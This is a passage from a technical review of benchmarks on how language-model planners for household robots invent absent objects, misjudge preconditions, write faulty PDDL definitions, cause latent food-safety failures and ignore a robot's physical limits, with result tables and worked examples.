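### Four kinds of mismatch

| Change | Request | Objects in the scene | What a model wrote |
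| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name an absent object | Put books on the shelf without bumping into the printer | Two books, shelf | The robot does not touch the printer |
| Remove a needed object | Put the books into the carton | Floor, shelf, carton | Two books are in the carton |
| Rename objects with synonyms | Leave the soap in the bucket and put the bucket next to the sink | Detergent, pail, basin | The detergent is in the pail; the bucket is next to the basin |
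| Replace the whole scene | Put the book on the shelf | Scanner, table, floor | The book is on the shelf |

The original goal is still correct when unneeded objects are absent or synonyms are used, because neither changes what the person wants. When needed objects are missing, the correct response in HEAL is to write no goal.

The test has 2,574 altered prompts, 1,596 from VirtualHome and 978 from BEHAVIOR. Almost half remove an object the task needs. Chakraborty and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, ranging from small ones that could run on a robot to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

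### CHAIR and POPE by hand

Both of HEAL's measures come from research on image descriptions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR to count objects that a caption mentions but the picture doesn't contain. HEAL uses these versions:

- CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned
- POPE = absent objects on the test's list that the output mentions / all absent objects on that list

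Suppose a person asks the robot to wash a jacket, and the altered request also mentions a microwave, a dishwasher and a vacuum cleaner, none of which is there. The room has a washing machine, soap and the jacket. A model writes four conditions:

1. The jacket is in the washing machine.
2. The soap is in the washing machine.
3. The washing machine is on.
4. The washing machine is next to the dishwasher.

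The goal includes four different objects, and only the dishwasher is absent, so CHAIR is 1/4, or 25%. The list of absent objects has three entries, and the goal includes one of them, so POPE is 1/3, or 33%.

If the model had written only conditions 3 and 4, CHAIR would double to 50%, although the model still invented just one object. POPE would stay at 33%. If the model had instead added a tumble dryer to the original four conditions, CHAIR would rise to 40%, but POPE would still be 33% because the dryer isn't on the list.

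HEAL also changes POPE. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE because CHAIR scores depended on the wording of the instruction. One model, LLaVA, scored 10.5% when asked for a short caption and 18.8% when asked for a brief description. The original POPE asks the model directly whether an object is in the picture, while HEAL's version checks whether the model's output mentions the object, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

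### What happened when the room didn't fit

These are some of the VirtualHome results for objects, in per cent. All columns show CHAIR except the last:

| Model | Unchanged task | Absent object named | Needed object removed | Synonyms | Scene replaced | Scene replaced, POPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 40.1 |
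| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 | 66.5 |

The larger models rarely invented objects when the task was unchanged. The high scores in the other columns mostly reflect models following requests that named or implied an object missing from the room.

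With thinking turned on, so that it reasoned at length before answering, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower where the task was still possible and higher where needed objects were missing. Reasoning that Chakraborty and colleagues published from two smaller models suggests why. One of these models noticed that the washing machine wasn't on the list, but decided that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it".

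A robot that can see only one room could reasonably guess that there is a washing machine elsewhere in the home, since many homes have one. The robot should then go and look, but HEAL gives the model no way to search.

Scores were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions are closer to the goals. With the scene replaced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned no absent objects there. GPT-4o had a CHAIR of 31.9% but a POPE of 9.9%. One possible reason is that an empty answer lowers POPE but not CHAIR. Suppose three objects are missing for each of 100 requests. A model writes nothing for 90 requests and mentions only the three missing objects for each of the other ten. If the counts are pooled, CHAIR is 30/30, or 100%, and POPE is 30/300, or 10%.

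HEAL also applies CHAIR to states, but it counts only states that the simulator doesn't allow for an object, such as "arranged" for a chair. The open-fridge plan would score zero, because "open" is an allowed state for a fridge. GPT-4o's low state score in VirtualHome (1.4% with the scene replaced) is therefore not evidence that its plans were right about which doors were open.

In a small test where requests named objects missing from the room, three vision-language models mentioned fewer of these objects when given both a picture and a text list than when given either alone. Gemma 3 12B mentioned 36.7% of them with only the picture, 33.0% with only the list and 24.1% with both.

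### Telling the model about its mistake

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two ways of correcting three small models. Knowledge-Augmented Feedback tells the model that its answer doesn't match the scene and asks for a revision. Self-Correcting Woodpecker also names the objects that aren't there. These are the POPE scores in VirtualHome, in per cent:

| Model | Absent object named: first answer | After general feedback | After naming the objects | Scene replaced: first answer | After general feedback | After naming the objects |
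| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.0 | 65.5 | 5.3 | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72.7 | 47.7 | 0.3 | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

Feedback that named the missing objects worked almost perfectly when the request mentioned an object unnecessarily, because the model could delete the printer and keep the rest of the goal. When the scene was replaced, deleting every missing object would leave no goal, and Qwen still mentioned 42% of the missing objects after feedback had pointed out the ones it had used.

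Software that can list which objects in a goal are missing from the room could also block that goal, rather than relying on the model to revise it. In a home, though, the software would need a reliable list of the objects present.

Ogunleye, Abdelrahman and Lourentzou (2026), in *3D-VCD*, tried to prevent inventions while the model was writing. Their method scores each possible next word twice, once with the ordinary request and once with a version that mentions absent objects, and combines the results:

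new score = 2 × (score with ordinary request) − (score with altered request)

In an invented example, "bed" scores 4 with the ordinary request and 3 with the altered one, while "microwave" scores 3 and 4. The new scores are 5 and 2, so "bed" leads by three points instead of one.

On HEAL's tasks that name absent objects, the method lowered Qwen's object CHAIR score from 4.13% to 3.55%. It cut Qwen's state score from 16.45% to 5.00% but raised Llama 3's from 9.49% to 12.43%. The object result is hard to interpret because Chakraborty and colleagues had measured 15.8% for the same Qwen model on what appears to be the same test, a difference much larger than the improvement. The method also needs a clean version of the request, but a robot at home would have only what the person said.

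### Turning on the shower instead

When an object is missing, a model can use the wrong real object instead of inventing the missing one. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, a model set the goal of turning on the shower. When asked to wax the dust off a vehicle, a model wrote that the bed and the door should be free of dust. When asked to stroke a cat, a model wrote that there was no cat and then set a goal of picking up some clothes.

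All three goals have a CHAIR and a POPE of zero because every object in them exists. They could still do more harm than a goal that includes an invented object. A robot that looks for a missing washing machine will probably fail and report the failure, whereas a robot told to turn on the shower would do it.

To see how common this was, Chakraborty and colleagues looked at VirtualHome answers that invented nothing after the scene had been replaced. The correct response was to refuse or write an empty goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 73.7% of these answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66.4% and Llama 3.3 70B in 19.0%. About a third of Claude's answers in this group therefore set a goal using whatever the room contained.

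Avoiding invented objects didn't make Claude's goals accurate, even when the task was possible. When the request named an absent object and Claude ignored it, Claude's goals had an F1 of 39.1%, almost the same as the 39.6% for the unchanged tasks.

The instructions for the home assistant *CarryOn* forbid the planner from replacing the requested object with another, on the grounds that the robot can't undo an action on the wrong object, while a failed search ends quickly and someone can correct it. The planner also can't order the robot to handle an object that is neither in view nor recorded in its memory of the room.

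### Harmless inventions

Some of the "inventions" that HEAL counts would cause little trouble. In the bucket example, the model correctly matched the pail to the bucket but used both names. Planning software might treat these as two objects, but a list of synonyms would fix that. Rohrbach and colleagues used such a list in 2018 to count "player" as a person. HEAL's synonym test doesn't use one because it checks for exact names.

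A program requires exact object names, but a wrong name is weak evidence that the planner has misunderstood the room. Claude's highest CHAIR score in VirtualHome, 31.0%, is therefore weak evidence of misunderstanding, because it came from the synonym test, where the needed objects were all present under other names.

Some of the synonyms may also have been poor. GPT-4o wrote them under a rule against reusing any part of the original name, and the example in its instructions changed "dining room" to "mess hall". A model that used "dining room" instead would have been counted as hallucinating, even though that is the right term for a room in an ordinary home.

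If the room has no printer, the robot can't touch it, so the condition "do not touch the printer" is always true. Mentioning the printer could still matter if the software rejects unknown names or sends the robot to find the printer first, but otherwise the books reach the shelf as intended. CHAIR and POPE give this mention the same weight as a missing washing machine that the whole task depends on.

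### Tests of newer models

Newer models still make these mistakes, though invented names seem to cause a small share of failures when the request fits the room. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 100 cooking tasks, and between 66 and 85 of each model's plans contained a step that couldn't run. Across all six models in the test, the most common problem was ignoring the agent's physical limits. Objects or actions that didn't exist accounted for a small but notable share of the failures.

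*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) covers language-model agents in general and includes tasks that can't be solved. Models handled explicit contradictions much better than missing information, which they often made up. GPT-5 was the most robust, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when the testers had removed a tool the task needed.

*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also gives one example. The model was given a picture of tools and had to point to the items on a list. Version 1.5 pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't there, and version 1.6 didn't. Because this is a single picture chosen by the developer, it doesn't show how often either version makes this error.

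*Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot search, which HEAL does not. It tested three planners, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, in 1,350 trials of household tasks in the Habitat simulator. When an object was absent, the robot was supposed to check likely places, report that it was missing and finish whatever it still could. Under HEAL, the correct output in that case would be no goal at all, which seems too strict if only one of several items is missing.

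The best planner, ReAct, chooses one step at a time and sees the result before choosing the next. Its score, which combines the share of the task completed with efficiency, fell by 14.0 percentage points when objects were absent, even though the missing objects didn't count against it. In some failed trials it kept returning to places it had already searched. Its score fell further, by 18.8 points, when the object was inside a closed container. Giving up sooner would save time when an object is absent, but could lower the score even more when the object is in a closed container.

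The planners used a wrong object in 0.9% to 3.6% of all trials. These rates include trials with nothing missing, so they don't show how often a planner uses a wrong object when the right one is missing.

In other trials, Muriki and colleagues replaced the requested object with an acceptable substitute, which the robot was supposed to use. ReAct's score barely changed, but the score fell by 12.7 points for Tru-POMDP, a planner that keeps several guesses about the goal and the locations of objects. A strict ban on substitution like *CarryOn*'s would prevent the shower mistake, but it would also stop a robot from bringing a glass when all the mugs are dirty and the person would gladly accept either.

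## ViPlan: preconditions wrongly judged met or unmet

A planner that names only objects that exist can still be wrong about their state. If it treats an open window as shut, it will send the robot to open the window. A robot often has to judge such states from camera images. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a vision-language model makes those judgements.

They compared two methods. In direct planning, the model sees a picture, the goal and the possible actions, and chooses the next action itself. In the other method, the model only answers yes-or-no questions about the picture, and conventional planning software does the rest:

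1. The model answers a question about each possible fact, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", to describe the starting scene.
2. The software searches for a plan that reaches the goal.
3. Before each action, the model answers a question about each precondition.
4. After the action, it answers a question about each expected effect.
5. If an answer differs from what the action's definition predicts, the model describes the scene again and the software makes a new plan.

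The tests had 75 block-stacking tasks and 75 household tasks with a simulated robot. In the household tasks, the camera showed only part of the room, so both methods received correct information about everything out of view. These are the average success rates for five open models:

| Method | Blocks | Household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct planning | 9% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 46% | 5% |

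GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. The stronger models were almost always right about which block was on or beside another, but in the household tasks even the strongest were right less than 90% of the time about whether something was open, within reach or next to something else.

Small error rates add up, because one household task can require up to 120 answers. If each answer had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 120 would be right only 30% of the time (0.99^120 ≈ 0.30). A single wrong answer can ruin a task, though not every wrong answer does.

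Direct planning did better in the household tasks, but not necessarily because the model saw the room more accurately. When Merler and colleagues gave one model, InternVL3.5 38B, blank images, its success rate stayed at 24% in the household tasks but fell from 16% to 4% in the blocks tasks. In the household tasks, it seems to have relied on the text and general knowledge of homes.

### A blocked move and an open window

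In one of the block tasks, the robot needs to move an orange block to another column, which it can do only if nothing is on top of the block. The attempt fails as follows:

1. The model has to say whether the orange block is the topmost one in its column.
2. It is, but the model answers no.
3. The software rules out the move, although it is valid and necessary.
4. The model still describes the block as covered, and no action can uncover it because nothing is on it.
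5. The software finds no plan, and the task ends.

Asking again is unlikely to help. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers repeatable, and the picture hasn't changed.

The opposite mistake occurs in a household task whose goal is to have two windows open:

1. The first window is already open, but the model sees no gap between the panes and judges it shut.
2. The "open" action requires the window to be shut and within reach, so both preconditions appear to hold.
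3. The robot tries to open the window, and the simulator rejects the action.
4. Nothing in the room has changed, so the model may make the same judgement again.
5. The software can then order the same action repeatedly, possibly without end.

A single wrong fact can make one action's precondition appear unmet and another's appear met. Suppose the fridge is open but the model classifies it as shut. The software rules out "take out the juice", which requires an open door, and allows "open the fridge", which requires a shut one. The robot then keeps trying to open the fridge instead of taking out the juice.

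Merler and colleagues tried giving the model the action that had failed and its own earlier answers. The household success rate rose from 4% to 5%, too small a difference to count as an improvement. They examined several failures by hand but don't report how often each mistake occurred. Their simulator leaves everything unchanged after an invalid action, whereas a real robot might push against the window frame.

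### When the model writes the conditions

People supplied the action definitions in ViPlan. In some other systems, the language model writes the PDDL itself. It produces a domain file, which defines the actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

Here is a faulty definition of "take out" from the fridge example:

```
(:action take-out
  :parameters (?item ?container)
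  :precondition (and (robot-at ?container)
                     (inside ?item ?container)
                     (unlocked ?container)
                     (gripper-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?item)
               (not (inside ?item ?container))
               (not (gripper-empty))))
```

It leaves out the requirement that the container is open and adds a needless one, that it is unlocked. The starting facts in the problem file are correct:

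```
(:init (robot-at sofa)
       (inside juice fridge)
       (gripper-empty))
```

Planning software treats any fact missing from this list as false, so when (open fridge) is missing, it treats the fridge as shut. Adding (open fridge) would make the problem file incorrect.

This table shows what each fault does on its own if the goal is for the person to have the juice. To keep the plans short, the robot doesn't have to close the fridge afterwards.

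| Fault | Plan | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Go to the fridge, open it, take out the juice, go to the sofa, hand over the juice | The person gets the juice |
| Missing requirement: "open" left out of the definition | Go to the fridge, take out the juice, go to the sofa, hand over the juice | The robot reaches for the juice through a shut door |
| Needless requirement: "unlocked" added to the definition | None | The robot stays where it is |
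| False fact: (open fridge) added to the problem file | Go to the fridge, take out the juice, go to the sofa, hand over the juice | The robot reaches for the juice through a shut door |

The missing requirement and the false fact produce the same plan but need different repairs. Deleting the false fact fixes the plan for this request, but the missing requirement would cause the same problem with every shut cupboard and drawer until someone corrected the definition.

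With this needless requirement, the software can't find a plan, because the starting facts don't list the fridge as unlocked and no action can unlock it. If the robot had an "unlock" skill, the software might add a pointless unlocking step.

With both faults in one definition, as above, the software finds no plan. The missing requirement causes trouble only after an engineer deletes "unlocked".

### A door that wasn't there

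In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models write both files while exploring simulated homes described in text, and update them whenever the models saw something new. In one of their examples, a needless requirement led to a false fact.

The task was to find a coin. The model defined "move" so that the agent could go between places only through an open door. This worked until the agent reached a backyard with a driveway to the south and no door in between, which meant the agent could never walk to the driveway under that definition. The model listed a nonexistent closed door there, and the software planned to open it and go through.

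The simulator returned a message that there was no door to open. The model then changed the domain file to allow for places with no door between them, and the agent walked to the driveway. Deleting the false door alone would have left the agent stuck in the backyard.

Gong and colleagues also examined 27 errors that the model o3-mini failed to fix in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. About a third were mistakes in the form of the PDDL, such as mismatched names. Another third were wrong preconditions or effects, such as a "put" action that did not require the robot to be holding the object.

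The remaining errors were in the problem file. In one case, the model listed a wine bottle in a cabinet without having seen one, much like the invented objects in HEAL. It also set impossible goals and forgot rooms it had already visited. Going by the rough shares Gong and colleagues give, problem-file errors account for only about nine of the 27. That is too few to rank the causes, although the paper calls these errors dominant.

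A successful run doesn't prove that the definitions are right. Gong and colleagues took ten domain files from successful coin searches and reused them in new searches. Only three were complete. Those three led to success in 20 of 30 new searches (67%), compared with 28 of 70 (40%) for the seven faulty files. The faulty files had worked in the original searches probably because those searches didn't depend on the missing parts.

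### Can a model spot a faulty definition?

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted more of these faults in *Text2World*, where they asked language models to write definitions for 101 planning domains from plain descriptions. The descriptions explained what each action does but left out its preconditions and effects, so the models had to infer them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with two worked examples in its prompt, got 24 of the 101 domains right. Another 12 had syntax errors, and 65 had semantic errors. In a breakdown of 91 semantic errors, 27 were incomplete or incorrect preconditions and 10 were unnecessary preconditions. Although the 27 include incorrect preconditions as well as omissions, the result resembles the Embodied Agent Interface's finding in BEHAVIOR that planners missed steps far more often than they added them.

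As a safeguard, a language model could review the definitions before the robot uses them. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's judgments with people's. The two matched 55.0% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random. The model caught 45.0% of the faulty definitions, and 56.2% of those it flagged were faulty. At these rates, in a batch of 20 faulty and 20 sound definitions, it would catch nine faulty ones, miss 11 and wrongly flag seven sound ones.

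These were older models, and a current one might do better. But the task is hard for any reviewer, because nothing in the text shows that a requirement is missing. For example, the faulty "take out" definition looks reasonable until the reviewer thinks of a case where the door is shut.

Some faults are only naming errors. *LookPlanGraph* reports that when Llama 3.2 90B wrote PDDL problem files for an older planning method, it often used "on" where the domain file had "on-state". It also wrote "off" where the correct form was "not on-state". The model had apparently chosen the right condition but used a name the software didn't recognise. Unlike a missing requirement, an unknown name is easy for a program to detect.

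### Reporting the failure to the model

CAPE, a 2022 system, was an early attempt to repair failing plans. When a step failed, it reported the unmet precondition to the language model and prompted it for a corrective step. In the open-fridge plan, CAPE would report that the fridge is shut, and the model would add a step to open it.

Gong and colleagues used the same idea to repair PDDL files. If the software found no plan, or a step failed in the simulator, the model received the error message and revised the files, with up to five attempts per error. These are the success rates for o3-mini:

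| Method | Coin search | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model chooses the actions directly | 52% | 5% |
| Model writes PDDL, no repair | 49% | 3% |
| Model writes PDDL, with repair | 86% | 38% |

Writing PDDL wasn't always the better choice. In the coin search, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 94% of runs when it chose actions directly and in 48% when it wrote PDDL with repair.

This kind of repair needs informative error messages. The simulators often returned only "Nothing happens", so Gong and colleagues wrote more specific messages by hand, such as one for when the agent can't move because a door is closed. A robot would have to work out the cause itself, perhaps with a vision-language model that makes the mistakes seen in ViPlan. The simulator also undid the failed plan's earlier steps before the next attempt, which a robot can't do if it has already spilled the juice.

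### Checking the step before the robot moves

Software can also repair some steps without asking the model again, as *LookPlanGraph* does when it adds a missing "open" step. In 29 simulated office tasks, turning off its corrections cut the success rate from 62% to 24%.

In SCLPlan, described in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025), an engineer writes the preconditions and effects of every action in PDDL. When the language model proposes a step, the software checks the step's preconditions and, if one is unmet, looks for actions that would make it true. A second program keeps searching for a complete plan and takes over when it finds one.

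These are the success rates with GPT-4o:

| Test | Tasks | Language model alone | With precondition check | Full SCLPlan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 62% | 97% | 99% |
| Harder simulated tasks | 16 | 31% | 75% | 94% |

With only the precondition check in use, 23% of the steps GPT-4o proposed in ALFWorld were invalid. The check turned 70% of these into steps the robot could carry out.

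Byrd and colleagues also tried ten tasks on a real four-legged robot with an arm. The language model alone completed five, the version with the precondition check completed seven, and the full system completed all ten. The language model alone had completed all three tasks that the precondition-check version failed. Given that and the small number of tasks, the difference between five and seven could be due to chance.

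SCLPlan's 99% in ALFWorld is far above the 38% that Gong and colleagues achieved, but their model had to write the definitions itself. The two teams also used different language models and selections of tasks. Still, the gap suggests that an engineer's correct definitions can help a lot. However, someone has to write them for each robot and update them whenever the robot gains a skill.

Even with correct definitions, a precondition check can give the wrong result if the robot's record is wrong. If the record lists the shut fridge as open, the check will approve "take out the juice". The check also doesn't test whether a permitted step is sensible. When told to clean a coffee room after a party, LookPlanGraph's planner failed to distinguish paper cups from a reusable metal one in deciding what to throw away. The robot can put either kind of cup in the bin, so the preconditions hold for both.

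### SIMMER: when every step runs and the food is unsafe

In *SIMMER*, Lu and colleagues look for latent failures, in which a plan runs normally but spoils the result. In their example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Bacteria from the chicken reach the salad, and washing the board afterwards wouldn't make the salad safe.

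To detect this, the program marks the board as contaminated when raw meat touches it, then marks any food that touches the board later. At the end, it checks whether the robot has served marked food without cooking it. It also looks for problems such as a stove left on.

Each model wrote 100 cooking plans:

| Model | At least one step can't run | Latent failure | Latent failure only | No failure |
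| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 4 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 1 | 0 |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that up to 56% of plans had latent failures, but most of those plans also contained a step that couldn't run. The "latent failure only" column shows the plans that met every written precondition and still failed. For Gemini 3 Flash, these were half of the 34 plans in which every step could run.

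Reporting failed steps to the model didn't prevent latent failures. When GPT-5.4 used the step-by-step ReAct method, the average number of steps per plan that couldn't run fell from 1.75 to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Lu and colleagues point out that the program reports nothing when contamination spreads, and that replanning adds steps in which it can spread. Another possible reason is that more of the steps succeed, since a robot can't contaminate the board with chicken it never manages to pick up.

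Lu and colleagues got better results by prompting the model to predict what each action would change, check for problems and revise the action if necessary. The number of GPT-5.4 plans without any failure rose from 13 to 54 out of 100. In one task, the original plan had the robot handle raw bacon and then touch bread with unwashed hands, while the new plan had it handle the bread first.

Lu and colleagues also tested the prompt's two parts separately. Asking GPT-5.4 only to track the state of the kitchen reduced the number of steps that couldn't run but left latent failures almost unchanged, at 1.13 per plan. Asking it only to check for safety hazards halved latent failures, to 0.55 per plan. Tracking the kitchen's state therefore didn't help with contamination unless the model also looked for hazards.

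An engineer could guard against the hazard with an ordinary precondition that the board be clean before slicing. The software would then catch the salad plan before the robot moved. But the same rule would stop the robot from slicing onions on the chicken board for a stew, where cooking would make them safe. A more accurate rule, placed in the goal, would forbid serving contaminated food. For that to work, the action definitions would also have to include how contamination spreads and that cooking removes it.

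## PAC Bench: steps the robot's body cannot carry out

An action's written preconditions rarely cover all of the robot's physical limits. In the fridge example, "take out" requires an empty gripper, but a bottle can also be too wide for the gripper, too heavy for the arm or too far back on the shelf. If nobody has written these limits down, the planner has to guess them, and a wrong guess produces a capability error.

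One likely cause, though still a hypothesis, is that the planner's training text mostly describes what people do, while the prompt often gives few details of the robot. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that an AI coding agent needs no information about a body, whereas robots' bodies have no standard form. A result from *HELP* (2025), a planner for household tasks, fits this hypothesis. The part of the system that checks whether a task is feasible was right 77% of the time. It rejected "write Python code" but accepted folding the laundry and assembling a jigsaw, although the robot could only pick things up. The system may have accepted these two tasks because people do them at home, but the experiment didn't test the reason.

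### What PAC Bench asks

Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *PAC Bench*, tested whether vision-language models know the physical facts that decide if a robot can carry out an action. The name stands for three kinds of fact:

- *Properties* are an object's characteristics and state, such as its weight or whether it is sealed.
- *Affordances* are the actions an object allows, such as grasping or stacking.
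- *Constraints* are limits that can stop an action in a particular scene, such as an unstable stack.

The pictures include web photographs of household objects, photographs of a humanoid robot's worktable, and simulated scenes with blocks. For properties, the model picks an answer from a short list. For affordances, it has to name what an object can be used for, and for constraints, it has to determine whether anything prevents an action.

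| Questions | What they concern | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Properties | The object | Is it light, medium or heavy? |
| Affordances | The object | What can a chair be used for? |
| Size mismatch | Two objects | Can the blue block go inside the brown box? |
| Support | The scene | Can the red block come out from the bottom of the stack? |
| Stability | The scene | Can the green block come off the top of an unstable stack? |
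| Reachability | The scene and the body | Can someone pick up a block at the edge of the workspace? |
| Humanoid's table | The objects and the scene | Can a pen go into an upside-down pen stand? |

Some of the affordance labels are based on what a human body can do. The labels for a chair include sitting and climbing, so a model gets credit for naming them even though a robot arm bolted to a table can do neither.

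Only the reachability questions depend on the robot's body, but the prompt for them doesn't describe that body. The question is whether anything prevents "me" from picking up the block, and an answer counts as correct only if it states that the block is out of reach. Gundawar and colleagues tested general models without specifying a robot because developers build many robot systems on such models. But a wrong answer could simply mean that the model didn't know how long the arm was.

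Some questions about the humanoid's table mention the robot, such as whether it can stack the object near one hand on the object near the other. But the obstacles in the answer key are all in the objects or their arrangement, such as a cube that won't balance on a pyramid, so low scores on these questions are not evidence of capability errors.

### Scores by type

The constraint test covered 17 models, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each simulated type had ten scenes from three viewpoints, or 30 questions. These are the numbers of correct answers for six of the models:

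| Model | Size mismatch (of 30) | Support (of 30) | Stability (of 30) | Reachability (of 30) | Humanoid's table (of 53) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 18 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen 3 | 1 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The paper's main text reports 2,727 questions for the humanoid, but its appendix reports 53. The scores match the smaller number. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini's score of 22.6% is 12 out of 53.

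Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on reachability, with five correct answers, and nine of the 17 models got none right. The scoring was narrow, since an answer that the block might fall off the edge would count as wrong. The test also has no matching scenes in which the action is possible, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell a reachable block from an unreachable one.

Of the questions in PAC Bench, those about weight come closest to testing strength. On the humanoid's photographs, a model that always answered "light" would have been right about 49% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 43.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick, the best model, scored 59.2%. Even a correct answer of "heavy" wouldn't show whether a particular robot could lift the object, because one arm may carry 1 kg and another 20 kg.

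For affordances, Llama 4 Scout had the highest average, naming at least one expected use for 40.9% of objects across the categories and camera views. When a model had to name every expected use, almost all scores were zero. Some of these failures probably come from the labels or the scoring, because no model got credit for naming even one use of a fork or a spoon, and at least some of them very likely know what a fork is for.

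### Showing the model what the arm can reach

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVLM*, gave models the information about reach that PAC Bench leaves out. Their software draws a map of what a particular arm can reach in the current scene:

1. Before the robot starts work, the software samples many combinations of permitted joint angles and calculates where each one puts the gripper.
2. It stores these positions in a three-dimensional grid.
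3. A depth camera measures where each visible point is, and the software converts the measurements into the robot's coordinates.
4. The software looks up each point in the grid and shades the areas that the gripper can't reach in grey.

In step 1, a matrix for each joint describes how that joint turns and shifts the parts beyond it. Multiplying the matrices in order, T = T₁T₂…Tₙ, gives the gripper's position.

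What a robot arm can reach depends on how far its joints can bend as well as on its length. Suppose an arm moves in a plane and has a 50 cm upper section and a 30 cm forearm. It can reach 80 cm from the shoulder when straight, and 20 cm when folded back completely. If the elbow can bend no more than 90 degrees from straight, the nearest point the arm can reach is √(50² + 30²), or about 58 cm, from the shoulder. A cup 40 cm from the shoulder is then too close to reach.

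Zhou and colleagues tested models on 1,300 questions about six robot arms, such as whether an object was within reach. These scores are averages across the arms in each group:

| Model | Two real arms | Four simulated arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o with the map | 67.4% | 58.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 58.4% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.5 with the map | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| PhysVLM | 63.5% | 74.8% |

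The team trained PhysVLM, a small model, to use the maps. It did best on the simulated arms, but its training data included the same four types of arm. On the two real arms, which were new to it, GPT-4o and Claude did better once they had the map.

These gains support the idea that missing information about the body causes some errors. But the gains were small in simulation, so supplying the information doesn't ensure that a model can use it. The experiment also doesn't test whether human-centred training text causes the errors.

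In a planning test, the robot had to put one object into another. When everything was within reach, GPT-4o succeeded in 75.9% of trials and PhysVLM in 69.2%. When some objects were too far away, the planner had to tell the robot to move closer first, and success fell to 35.8% for GPT-4o and 48.4% for PhysVLM.

A plan that leaves out the step of moving closer misses a precondition. If the arm were bolted to a table, the same plan would contain a capability error.

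### Planning for different robots

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RoboBench*, compared plans for different types of robot. Half of each plan's score is the share of reference steps it includes. For the other half, a language model simulates the plan and counts how many of the required changes it achieves. The current version includes newer models than the other tests in this section:

| Planner | One arm | Two arms | Mobile robot |
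| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.4 without pictures | 83.5 | 66.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 69.9 | 79.9 |
| People | 72.5 | 41.9 | 41.6 |

All the models in the table scored lowest on the two-armed robots of these three types. Luo and colleagues attribute this to training mostly on one-armed robots, which would be a different cause from too much text about two-handed people. The comparison can't establish the cause, because the tasks also differ between robots. A fairer test would change only the robot and keep the request and the scene the same.

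The scores also seem to depend little on seeing the robot. GPT-5.4 lost less than four points without pictures, and people familiar with robotics scored lower than every model in the table. The scores may therefore depend more on matching the reference plan than on respecting the robot's limits.

RoboBench separately tests whether models can identify the type of robot in a picture. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 76.7%, compared with 80.7% for people. A planner that mistakes a one-armed robot for a two-armed one could easily write a plan that needs two hands, but RoboBench doesn't measure how often this mistake leads to a bad plan.

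Its error categories don't isolate capability errors either. "Impossible actions" covers only actions missing from the permitted list, such as "teleport". Ordering the robot to pick up something too heavy wouldn't count, because "pick up" is a permitted action.

### Leaving the measurements to other software

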